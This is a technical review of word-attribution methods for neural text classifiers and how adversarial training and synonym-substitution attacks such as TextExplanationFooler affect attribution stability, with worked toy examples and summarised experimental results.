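# Attribution stability and saliency quality in adversarially trained text classifiers

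## Word attributions and adversarial training in text classifiers

A text classifier assigns a passage to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review positive or negative, or an online comment toxic or harmless. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell the reason for a prediction by reading the parameters. A common substitute is an attribution, a list of scores for how much each word counted for or against the prediction. Software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights over the text.

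Developers want such scores mainly for finding faults. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, mention sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews. When a review contains a rating such as "7 / 10", these classifiers learn to ignore most of the remaining text. Test accuracy will not reveal this fault if the test reviews also contain ratings, but an attribution that ranked the rating highest would.

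Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right answer on inputs that have been slightly altered to mislead it. In image recognition, it also tends to make attributions look cleaner. It is much less clear whether text classifiers benefit in the same way, and the answer depends on how the word scores are computed and what kind of alteration the training uses.

### Why gradients exist for vectors but not for words

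Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, write a classifier as two functions applied in turn:

$$F(s) = f(E(s))$$

Here $s$ is the text, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The embedding function $E$ looks up each token's vector of $d$ numbers in a table, so the text becomes a matrix $X$. The neural network $f$ then turns $X$ into one score per class.

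Because $f$ is differentiable, it has a gradient, which measures how much the score for "positive" would change if any one number in $X$, such as the third number in the vector for "dull", rose by a tiny amount. $E$ has no such gradient, since no word lies a tiny step away from "dull". Writing words as one-hot vectors (all zeros except for a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary) does not help, because the set of one-hot vectors does not allow infinitesimal changes, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) point out in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. A gradient-based attribution therefore describes how the classifier responds to changes in the vectors, and nearly all of those changes produce vectors that represent no word.

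### Gradient scores, LIME and attention

Gradient saliency is the simplest attribution. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ and $f_c$ for the score of class $c$. Then

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial f_c(X)}{\partial x_{ij}} \right|$$

This measures how quickly the class score moves when the token's vector moves. It has no sign, so it cannot separate words that favour a class from words that count against it, and it takes no account of the size of $x_i$. Gradient times input does both:

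$$G_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(X) \cdot x_i$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain gradient times input by analogy with linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature value to see what drove a prediction. They show that the method fails on the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so saliency and gradient times input both assign $x$ zero attribution, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

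Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $b$ to the input:

$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(b + \alpha (X - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, one half, by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the full rise. IG scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they advise checking the total of the scores against the difference in outputs.

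Choosing a baseline is difficult for text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero vector, though they concede that it corresponds to no valid text. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for "no information". Others use the average embedding, or the vector of a mask or unknown-word token. The 2017 paper also presented IG as the unique method with certain desirable properties, but later work produced counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) offers four replacement results, each with its own set of axioms. Completeness still holds, because it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

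LIME deletes or masks random subsets of words, records the prediction for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's coefficient is its score. The method needs only predictions, not gradients, so it works on any classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the sampled copies may all fall in a flat region of $f$, in which case the missing-credit problem returns.

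The layers of a Transformer (the architecture behind BERT, the pre-trained language model used in most of this research) mix token vectors using attention weights, which are positive, sum to one, and can be read as measures of each token's importance. The network already computes these weights, so using them takes no extra computation, but they may miss much of a token's influence. In a recurrent network with attention, for example, a token can also affect the output through the memory cell or the recurrent state. Ivankay and colleagues cite several papers that question whether attention weights show which words matter.

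### From many numbers to one score per word

A gradient has $d$ entries per token, but a reader wants one score per word, so someone has to choose a rule for merging them. A small example shows that the choice matters.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier reads the review "great cast, dull plot", adds up the four word vectors and applies the weights $w = (2, -1)$ to the total. It labels the review "positive" if the result is above zero.

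| Word | Vector | Gradient saliency | Gradient × input, per dimension | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.0, −0.5) | 3 | 2.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| cast | (0.2, 0.3) | 3 | 0.4, −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| dull | (−0.8, 0.6) | 3 | −1.6, −0.6 | −2.2 | 2.2 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| plot | (0.1, 0.4) | 3 | 0.2, −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

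Gradient saliency is 3 for every word, because the gradient with respect to each word vector is $w$ and $|2| + |-1| = 3$. Gradient times input (the signed sum) distinguishes between the words, and its four scores add up to 0.2, the classifier's output. IG with an all-zero baseline would give the same four scores, because the gradient of a linear function is constant along the line from the baseline to the input.

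The last three columns combine the same products by other rules. With absolute values, "great" and "dull" look like similar kinds of evidence, and "cast" ranks above "plot" even though "plot" changes the output twice as much. The maximum makes "plot" count as evidence in the film's favour. The average halves the signed sum and keeps the ranking, but the scores no longer add up to the output.

BERT and its relatives break rarer words into pieces, so they require a second merger, which combines the pieces' scores into one score per word. Suppose a word's three pieces score 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4, and a neighbouring one-piece word scores 0.5. Summing gives the split word 0.6, taking the maximum gives it 0.9 and averaging gives it 0.2, so it ranks above its neighbour under the first two rules but below it under the third. Yoo and Qi (2021) average the pieces' scores in *Towards Improving Adversarial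 Training of NLP Models*.

These effects show up in real classifiers. Bastings and colleagues ran four methods on one sentence with one BERT sentiment model. Gradient saliency with a Euclidean norm ranked the token "eastwood" most important, gradient times input and LIME ranked it least important, and IG ranked it somewhere in the middle. They count six variants of gradient saliency alone, since each of three merging rules can use the gradient of either the probability or the raw score behind it. To find out which variants work, they planted artificial tokens that determined the label, so the correct ranking was known in advance. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even when the planted patterns were simple, while a method with a reputation for being too simple did very well on BERT.

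*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared techniques across three tasks and three network types and found gradient-based ones the best overall. But "the saliency map of this model" is an incomplete description unless it includes the rule for merging values into a score for each word. Ivankay and colleagues use absolute values for saliency and a signed sum for IG, so any difference they find between the two methods is partly due to the merging rules.

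### Training on shifted vectors

Adversarial training has a standard form as two nested optimisations. For training texts with embeddings $X$ and labels $y$, a loss $L$ and parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X + \delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the shift $\delta$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that increases the classifier's loss most, and the outer problem is to choose parameters that keep the loss low even under that shift. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so the training algorithms differ mainly in how they approximate the solution.

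Miyato and colleagues take a single gradient step. They string the word vectors of a text together into one long vector $s$ and compute

$$r_{adv} = -\epsilon \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is a frozen copy of the current parameters. The shift points in the direction in which the probability of the correct label falls fastest. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss at $s + r_{adv}$. There is a loophole to close first: the network could make any fixed $\epsilon$ negligible by inflating its word vectors. So the vectors go through a normalisation that gives each coordinate a mean of zero and a variance of one.

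With the correct label "positive", $\epsilon = 0.1$ and no normalisation, the formula moves the vector of every word in "great cast, dull plot" by about $(-0.045, 0.022)$, a distance of 0.05. This lowers the output from 0.2 to about −0.25 and flips the prediction. None of the four shifted vectors matches the vector of any word.

If the loss is roughly linear near $X$, the loss after the worst shift is about $L(X) + \epsilon \|\nabla_X L\|_2$. Adversarial training minimises this loss, which pushes down the overall length of the gradient used to compute saliency. It does not determine how the remaining gradient is divided among the words, and a saliency ranking depends only on that division.

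Miyato and colleagues also extend to text an existing method, virtual adversarial training, which earlier work had applied mainly to images and which needs no label. It looks for the shift that most changes the model's own output distribution, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and penalises that change:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s + r_{v\text{-}adv}; \theta)\big]$$

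To find the shift, the algorithm adds a small random vector to $s$, takes the gradient of the divergence there and rescales it to length $\epsilon$. This calculation uses no labels, so the method can also train on unlabelled text. On IMDB, it cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise of the same size did worse than every adversarial variant. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss.

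Two later algorithms applied the approach to BERT-type models. One of them, *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2019), takes $K$ gradient steps instead of one and projects $\delta$ back into the ball whenever it leaves. The backward pass that computes the gradient for $\delta$ also gives the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB accumulates these parameter gradients over the $K$ steps and updates the model once with their average. It raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

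*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ordinary loss on clean text and adds a smoothness penalty. The penalty is the largest symmetrised KL divergence between the model's output at $X$ and its output at any point within $\epsilon$ of $X$, where $\epsilon$ is only $10^{-5}$ per coordinate. A further term discourages each update from moving the model's outputs far from those of the previous step.

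The methods in all three papers were meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and security was a secondary goal at most. Miyato and colleagues explicitly rule it out as a goal, arguing that a real attacker types words and cannot access the embedding layer.

### Training on swapped words

Word-substitution training uses alterations that an attacker could type. The inner problem is then a search over sentences, and a large one. A text of $N$ words with $M$ possible substitutes each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions, which for 20 words and 20 substitutes is roughly $3 \times 10^{26}$. A2T ("Attacking to Training"), the algorithm of Yoo and Qi, searches greedily:

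1. Train for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the original texts.
2. Before each of three further epochs, shuffle the data and attack texts until the successful attacks amount to 20% of the training set. Skip the texts on which the attack fails.
3. To attack a text, rank its words by the sum of absolute values of the loss gradient at each word's embedding. This takes one forward and one backward pass.
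4. Starting from the top of the ranking, look up the 20 nearest neighbours of each word in counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
5. Discard a neighbour if its cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.8, if it is a different part of speech, or if DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) rates the new sentence below 0.9 in similarity to the old one.
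6. Keep the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and go on to the next word. Stop when the prediction is wrong, or when 10% of the words are new, or after 200 queries to the model.
7. Train on the originals and the altered texts together, with equal weight on the two losses.

Most of these choices save time. Image researchers usually generate new adversarial examples for every mini-batch, but a text attack needs helper networks that will not fit in GPU memory beside the model being trained, so A2T generates its examples before each epoch. Ranking words by gradient is also faster than the older method of deleting each word in turn. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, A2T took 5,988 seconds, while TextFooler, an earlier attack that uses deletion, took 17,268.

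The ranking in step 3 is a gradient-saliency ranking because, with the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient is the gradient of the correct class's log-probability with the sign reversed. A2T therefore alters texts at the words with the highest saliency, so anyone who later measures the saliency of an A2T-trained model is measuring a quantity that was used to choose which words to change during training.

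The training reduced the success rate of the attack used in it from 42.9% to 12.7% on a BERT model for IMDB. Protection against other attacks is less consistent. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB but rose slightly on Yelp reviews, from 55.9% to 57.9%. Accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49%, but fell to 93.05% when Yoo and Qi used a language model instead of the synonym table to generate substitutes. They suspect that such substitutes fit the context but sometimes change the meaning, which would leave the training text with the wrong label.

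### A small ball and a distant synonym

Embedding-space training moves every word slightly, while word-substitution training moves a few words far and leaves the rest unchanged. In the toy example, suppose "fine" has the vector $(0.7, -0.2)$. Swapping "great" for "fine" lowers the output from 0.2 to −0.7, more than the adversarial shift did. The two vectors are 0.42 apart, over four times the entire budget of 0.1, so training inside that ball would never include the swap.

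Published settings suggest a similar gap. Miyato and colleagues report that $\epsilon = 5$ works well on IMDB, where a review averages 239 words and each word has 256 coordinates. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an average review, moves each word by about 0.32. When every coordinate is scaled to unit variance, two words drawn at random from the reviews are about 22.6 apart. Synonyms are presumably closer than random pairs, but they would have to be about seventy times closer for an evenly spread shift to reach one.

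Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-based adversary "strictly stronger" than a text-based one because it can make changes that no text can express. This would hold if its perturbations were unbounded, but they are restricted to a small norm ball. A text-based adversary can therefore substitute synonyms whose embeddings lie outside that ball and are out of reach for the embedding-based one.

Enlarging the ball is not an obvious fix, because a ball wide enough to include the synonyms of "good" could well include "bad" too, and the label would then be wrong. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" is one of the ten nearest neighbours of "good", since the two words appear in the same grammatical positions.

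Some methods fall between the two kinds. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, allow a vector to move only towards one neighbouring word, and they cancel the smaller shifts so that few words move. As a result, the altered texts score as more natural under a language model, though the shifted vectors generally still do not reach the neighbouring word's vector.

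The size of the ball also matters for attributions. Gradient saliency depends on $f$ near $X$, where embedding-space training acts, while IG depends on $f$ along the whole line from the baseline to $X$. In the IMDB setting above, a typical review lies about 247 units from the all-zero baseline, so a ball of radius 5 covers the last 2% of that line. Training may well smooth $f$ outside the ball, but the objective does not require it, so there is no strong reason to expect saliency and IG to respond in the same way.

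Either kind of training could make word attributions more stable, more faithful or cleaner. An attribution is stable if it stays much the same when the input changes slightly and the predicted class does not. Ivankay and colleagues found that swapping a few words is often enough to rearrange one. Faithfulness is how accurately the scores reflect what the model relied on, and Yoo and Qi report that A2T improves it. A clean attribution highlights a few words instead of spreading across the sentence, and its highlights fall on words that people would also pick, a property researchers call plausibility. Improving one of these qualities does not guarantee improving the others. The toy classifier gives every word in every review a saliency of 3, so its saliency map is perfectly stable but doesn't show a reader which words matter.

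## What it means for an attribution to be stable

Stability is a claim about the worst case: no small change to the text may move the scores far while the predicted class stays the same. Ivankay and colleagues write it as

$$r(s) = 1 - \max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} d\big[A(\tilde{s}, F),\, A(s, F)\big], \qquad \arg\max F(\tilde{s}) = \arg\max F(s)$$

Here $A(s, F)$ is the list of scores that the attribution method produces for text $s$ and classifier $F$, and $N(s)$ is the set of nearby texts, usually copies of $s$ with a few words swapped for synonyms. The distance $d$ between two lists of scores is half of one minus their Pearson correlation, so $r$ runs from 0 to 1.

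Nobody can check every text in $N(s)$, so a search algorithm looks for a damaging one. The true worst case is at least as bad as the one the search finds, so a weak search makes an attribution look more stable than it is. Changes that aren't chosen for their effect may do little. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), for instance, paraphrasing lowered a consistency score for BERT's attributions only from 0.110 to 0.095 on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences.

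The condition on the predicted class excludes cases where the attribution should change because the decision did. It also puts the classifier with more robust predictions at a slight disadvantage in a comparison, because that classifier keeps its label on more of the altered texts and so its maximum is taken over a larger set.

"Stability" also has an unrelated meaning in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), where an explanation is a selected set of features and is stable if adding a few more features leaves the prediction unchanged.

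### Dividing by the distance between texts

The definition above treats a barely noticeable synonym and a glaring one alike, provided both lie in $N(s)$. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide by how far the text has moved:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s} \in N(s)} \frac{d\big[A(\tilde{s}, F),\, A(s, F)\big]}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

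The condition on the class still applies. Averaging $k(s)$ over a dataset gives one number, $k(A, F)$, for an attribution method on a model, and a lower number means more stable attributions.

One of their examples, a news item about Intel's wi-fi chips, shows what the division adds. Two attacks altered it, and the attributions moved almost equally far, to Pearson correlations of 0.27 and 0.28 with the original. By the first definition the two results are nearly the same. But one altered text had a semantic similarity of 0.98 to the original and the other only 0.91, so $k$ was 20 for the first and 4 for the second. (The printed values fit a text distance of one minus the similarity. The formula in the paper halves that distance, which would double every $k$ but change no ranking.)

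The idea comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, who worked with tables and images. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They estimate the smallest such multiple for an explanation method in a small ball around each input, since nobody expects distant inputs to have similar explanations. They want this multiple to be low because an explanation of a point should also hold near that point, and because people can't use it to predict the model's behaviour nearby unless it does. They also warn that no single value is ideal, so the estimates are useful only for comparisons.

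For text, the denominator is the weak part of the ratio. Ivankay and colleagues try two versions, one based on sentence encoders (networks that turn a sentence into a vector) and one based on perplexity (how badly a language model predicts the text). Sentence encoders can miss a change of meaning. In one example, "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" became "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", yet their similarity was 0.97. The perplexity version uses the relative increase in perplexity, which is zero or negative whenever a swap makes the sentence more predictable, making the ratio meaningless.

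A ratio can also be large just because the text distance is tiny. An attribution distance of 0.02 over a text distance of 0.0005 gives $k = 40$, twice the value for 0.4 over 0.02, although no reader would notice an attribution change of 0.02. It is safer to report both distances along with the ratio, as Ivankay and colleagues do.

### Measuring the distance between two attributions

Suppose an attribution for "a rather dull film" is (0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.25). After one small change to the text, it becomes (0.10, 0.05, 0.55, 0.30), so the two lowest-ranked words, "a" and "rather", swap ranks. After another small change, it becomes (0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.60), so "film" replaces "dull" as the highest-ranked word.

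| Measure of similarity | Bottom two trade places | Top two trade places |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Pearson | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.96 | 0.47 |

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean. The subtraction matters for saliency and attention because their scores are never negative, so even a list that gave all four words 0.25 would have a cosine of 0.76 with the original. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to the ranks, and Kendall correlation is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Neither depends on where in the ranking a swap happens, so both give the harmless change and the serious one the same score.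 Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked words that the lists have in common, and the result can depend entirely on k.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, set three requirements for such a measure. A fall from first place to tenth should count for more than a fall from tenth to twentieth, the scores should matter as well as the ranks, and the measure must handle lists that contain different words, because replacing a word in the text removes it from LIME's list and adds its substitute. They choose rank-biased overlap, which averages the top-k overlap over all k with weights that shrink as k grows. In the table, the weight halves at each step. Comparing scores by position in the sentence also works when the words differ, but it matches each substitute with the word it replaced, however different the two are.

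### Robust predictions, retrained models and sampling noise

Robust predictions and stable attributions can each occur without the other. In the earlier toy classifier, swapping "great" for "fine" flips the label but leaves every saliency score unchanged. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the opposite case in an image classifier. The classifier gave an altered photograph the same class as the original with almost the same probability (0.7307 against 0.7308), but the two saliency maps looked very different.

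*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) separates changes in explanation from changes in prediction by also computing the rate of explanation changes over only the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. It is one of the few works to go beyond BERT-type models. Across all cases, including those in which the prediction changed, explanations changed more often for BERT and the closely related RoBERTa than for the text-generating models Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The gap was widest on full-length IMDB reviews.

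Stability is also different from agreement between training runs. To measure stability, one changes the input and keeps the model fixed, whereas measuring agreement involves retraining the model from a different random seed and comparing attributions for the same input. Two models can each be perfectly stable and still disagree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input.

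LIME itself adds noise because it samples altered texts at random. Burger and colleagues kept the input and classifier fixed and varied only the sample size, comparing explanations from 1,000 to 7,000 samples with those from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84% and 82% on two corpora and 71.5% on IMDB, which has longer documents. A change in a LIME attribution means little unless it exceeds this sampling variation. They add that earlier work with only 500 samples greatly overstated how much an attack could change LIME's scores. Gradient saliency and IG don't have this noise, so running them twice on the same text gives the same numbers.

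### A test with synonyms

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, built a stability test for text that works with any attribution method. The test goes through a sentence from the highest-scoring word down, greedily replacing up to four words with the synonyms that change the attribution ranking most. They considered an unchanged predicted class too loose a condition, so they also require that the probability of that class change by at most 0.1 for BERT, or 0.2 for a BiLSTM (an older recurrent network). The stability score is the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after the replacements, averaged over 200 test texts and three training runs.

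They set it beside comprehensiveness, an established score for faithfulness that measures how far the model's confidence falls when someone removes the top-ranked words. For both scores, higher is better. For BERT they found:

| Method | SST-2: comprehensiveness | SST-2: stability | Yelp: comprehensiveness | Yelp: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.202 | −0.343 | 0.166 | −0.254 |
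| Gradient saliency | 0.371 | 0.850 | 0.273 | 0.798 |
| Gradient × input | 0.257 | 0.336 | 0.240 | 0.559 |
| IG | 0.420 | 0.729 | 0.417 | 0.793 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.002 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness on both datasets but, apart from random scores, the worst stability on Yelp. Yin and colleagues conclude that the two criteria capture different notions of faithfulness. But sampling noise may explain part of the gap, since they ran LIME with at most 800 samples, well inside the range where Burger and colleagues found that such noise dominates.

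The two gradient methods in the table differ only in how they merge the same gradients, but their stability scores on SST-2 are 0.85 and 0.34. Yin and colleagues suspect that positive and negative products cancel in gradient times input, leaving scores close to zero that a slight disturbance can reorder.

The test's scores do not support comparisons between datasets, because four words are about a fifth of an average SST-2 sentence but only 3% of an average Yelp review, and the score is not divided by text distance. Two of the five altered texts printed for BERT exceed the test's own limit of 0.1, perhaps because the search stops only after crossing it. The search also begins with the most important words. Burger and colleagues object to this because replacing a word on which the prediction depends naturally changes the explanation.

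A method that scored words purely by position, with 1 for the first word, one half for the second and so on, would be more stable than any real method by these measures. Its Spearman correlation would always be 1 and its $k$ always 0, yet its scores would contain no information about the model. (If it gave every word the same score, the correlations would be undefined, because the scores would have no variance.) Something similar happens with images. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites a 2018 finding that a popular method called Guided Backpropagation works like an edge detector, whatever the model's parameters. So a high stability score counts in a method's favour only if another test has shown that the method's scores depend on the model.

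### The argument from similar inputs

Why should anyone expect stability from a faithful attribution? Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reconstruct the reasoning behind published evaluations and trace it to three assumptions. Under the *model assumption*, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which is why people take contradictory attributions from such models as a sign of unfaithfulness. Under the *linearity assumption*, some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which is what tests such as comprehensiveness need. The *prediction assumption* is the one behind stability. Spelled out, the argument runs:

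1. Two texts are similar, and the model's outputs on them are similar.
2. When a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, its reasoning on both is similar.
3. A faithful attribution reflects the reasoning, so similar reasoning gets similar scores.
4. Therefore, a method that gives the two texts very different scores is unfaithful.

Each premise is open to objection, including the similarity of the inputs in step 1. Synonym tables treat words as interchangeable when they are not. In the altered news items in the appendix of Yin and colleagues, General Motors becomes "comprehensive motors" and oil is priced by the "canon" instead of the barrel. People and models may also disagree about what is similar. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that complaints about instability can partly reflect the user's own idea of which cases are alike. Matching output labels are also weak evidence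 of similar reasoning. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that with two classes, even random reasoning would give the same label half the time.

Step 2 fails for some very simple models. One example is a classifier that scores each word and outputs the highest score. For "great cast, superb plot", it scores "great" at 2.0 and "superb" at 2.1, so it outputs 2.1. Replacing "superb" with "fine", which scores 1.9, lowers the output only to 2.0, which is now the score of "great". Gradient times input gives all the credit to "superb" in the first text and to "great" in the second. Both attributions are correct, so an attribution that stayed on the third word after the replacement would be wrong.

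Ju and colleagues show that a trained network can do the same. In their model, an extractor picks about 20% of the words in an SST-2 sentence and the classifier sees only those words, so we know which words it used. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the selection. With 10% of the words swapped, 31.8% of the sentences had an altered version whose selection shared no word with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% swapped, the figure was 50.5%. These percentages probably don't carry over to an ordinary BERT classifier, which reads the whole sentence and has no selection step to disrupt. The extractor also picks only about four words from a 19-word sentence, so it is not hard to change the whole selection. Still, the experiment refutes the general premise that similar texts with the same label imply similar reasoning.

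Step 3 is a problem because an attribution compresses a network's computation into one number per word. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any such approximation must deviate from the network's reasoning on some inputs. A worst-case search can find those inputs, so they expect every method to fail eventually and consider further counterexamples unproductive. They want graded measures of faithfulness instead, and a constant such as $k$ is at least graded.

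A mathematical result also counts against demanding stability everywhere. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution can both tell people how to change the model's decision and vary continuously with the input. For example, if a model accepts applicants with a very low or very high value of some feature, an applicant just below the middle should lower that value and one just above it should raise it, so two almost identical people need opposite advice.

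### Explainer or model

One way to find out why an attribution is unstable is to hold either the explainer or the model fixed and change the other. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP, another method that queries the model on altered inputs, to two classifiers of synthetic two-dimensional data. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network, so the difference in stability came from the model. They also applied several explainers to a single classifier of handwritten digits and added random noise to the images. LIME's scores sometimes changed dramatically while the predicted probability barely changed, and the gradient-based methods were more stable overall.

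Elangovan and Ting combined the two comparisons for chest X-rays. They compared each network's attributions on the same images before and after fine-tuning, so they measured stability under training rather than under changes of input. With one attribution method, InceptionV3 had the highest overlap between its two maps, 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With another, DenseNet201 led by 0.690 to 0.643. ResNet50V2 came last both times, so their description of a complete reversal is too strong. Still, their main conclusion that stability depends on both the model and the attribution method applies to text as well. A claim that some kind of training "makes attributions more stable" is therefore incomplete unless it names the attribution method.

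For gradient saliency, it is hard even to say what an error by the explainer would be. The gradient is an exact property of the model, and if it differs sharply between two neighbouring texts, then the model's slope really does differ. The most one can say against the method is that the slope at a single point was a poor choice of explanation. SmoothGrad answers that complaint by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a Lipschitz bound for SmoothGrad and for a variant of LIME that is proportional to

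$$\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

The numerator of the bound is the size of the model's largest gradient, while the width $\sigma$ of the added noise is a setting of the explanation method. Wider noise makes the scores more stable by blurring local detail, and in the extreme it leads back towards scores that are the same for every input. Adversarial training reduces the numerator by shrinking the model's gradients. But the bound limits the absolute change in the scores, whereas text researchers mostly measure correlations and ranks. Dividing all of a model's outputs by two halves its gradients and the bound but leaves every correlation, rank and top-k overlap unchanged.

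*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) offers a more direct way to diagnose whether instability comes from the explainer or the model. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. If the scores change a lot while the representation hardly changes, that points to the explainer; if both change a lot, the model may well be processing the two inputs differently. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model's representation can change a lot even if the model still relies on the same words. Planted tokens like those Bastings and colleagues used would give firmer evidence, since one could swap only words that the model is known not to need.

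How much the cause of instability matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer debugging a model needs an exact trace from output to input, including the erratic parts. They suggest that someone using the model to understand its subject matter instead needs the parts that hold steady, and may reasonably want explanations more robust than the model itself.

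To limit the instability caused by the model, Ju and colleagues propose testing attribution methods only on confident predictions or on adversarially trained models, whose reasoning should vary less between similar texts. Any remaining instability would then come from the attribution method. They assume that a classifier trained to keep its label also keeps its reasoning, but their own two-stage model kept its label while the words that determined it changed completely.

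## Attacks that change a text explanation but not the prediction

An attribution attack searches for a small change to the input that greatly changes the attribution scores but not the predicted class. Researchers first found such changes for image classifiers, where geometry helps explain them. A ReLU network's output is a surface of flat pieces joined at creases. Its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the creases, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts from earlier work. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against gradient times input, has one crease, at $x = 1$. Moving $x$ from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output by 0.01 but drops the gradient from 1 to 0.

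Because words are discrete, an attacker who edits text has to choose from a short list of substitutes, each some distance from the original word, and see how the scores change. Attacks on text explanations are therefore searches through word lists. They differ in which words they try first, where the substitutes come from, and what they count as a changed explanation.

### TextExplanationFooler

Ivankay and colleagues built TextExplanationFooler (TEF) to estimate how stable an attribution is in the worst case. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's outputs and the word scores, not its gradients or architecture. The attack may replace words but not add or delete them, and it works as follows:

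1. Replace each word in turn with an all-zero vector and recompute the attribution. The further the scores move, the higher the word ranks.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping stop words (common function words such as "the").
3. Look up its 15 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, the same kind of synonym table that A2T uses. Discard those with a different part of speech.
4. Try each remaining neighbour in the text. Reject any that changes the predicted class.
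5. Keep the neighbour that moves the attribution furthest from the original, measured by Pearson correlation, and go on to the next word with that swap in place.
6. Stop when the share of replaced words reaches a preset maximum.

The search is greedy, which keeps the computation manageable. For a 45-word news item with four words to replace, ranking the words takes 45 attributions, and testing substitutes takes about 60 more. Trying every combination of substitutes for those four words would take about 50,000 attributions.

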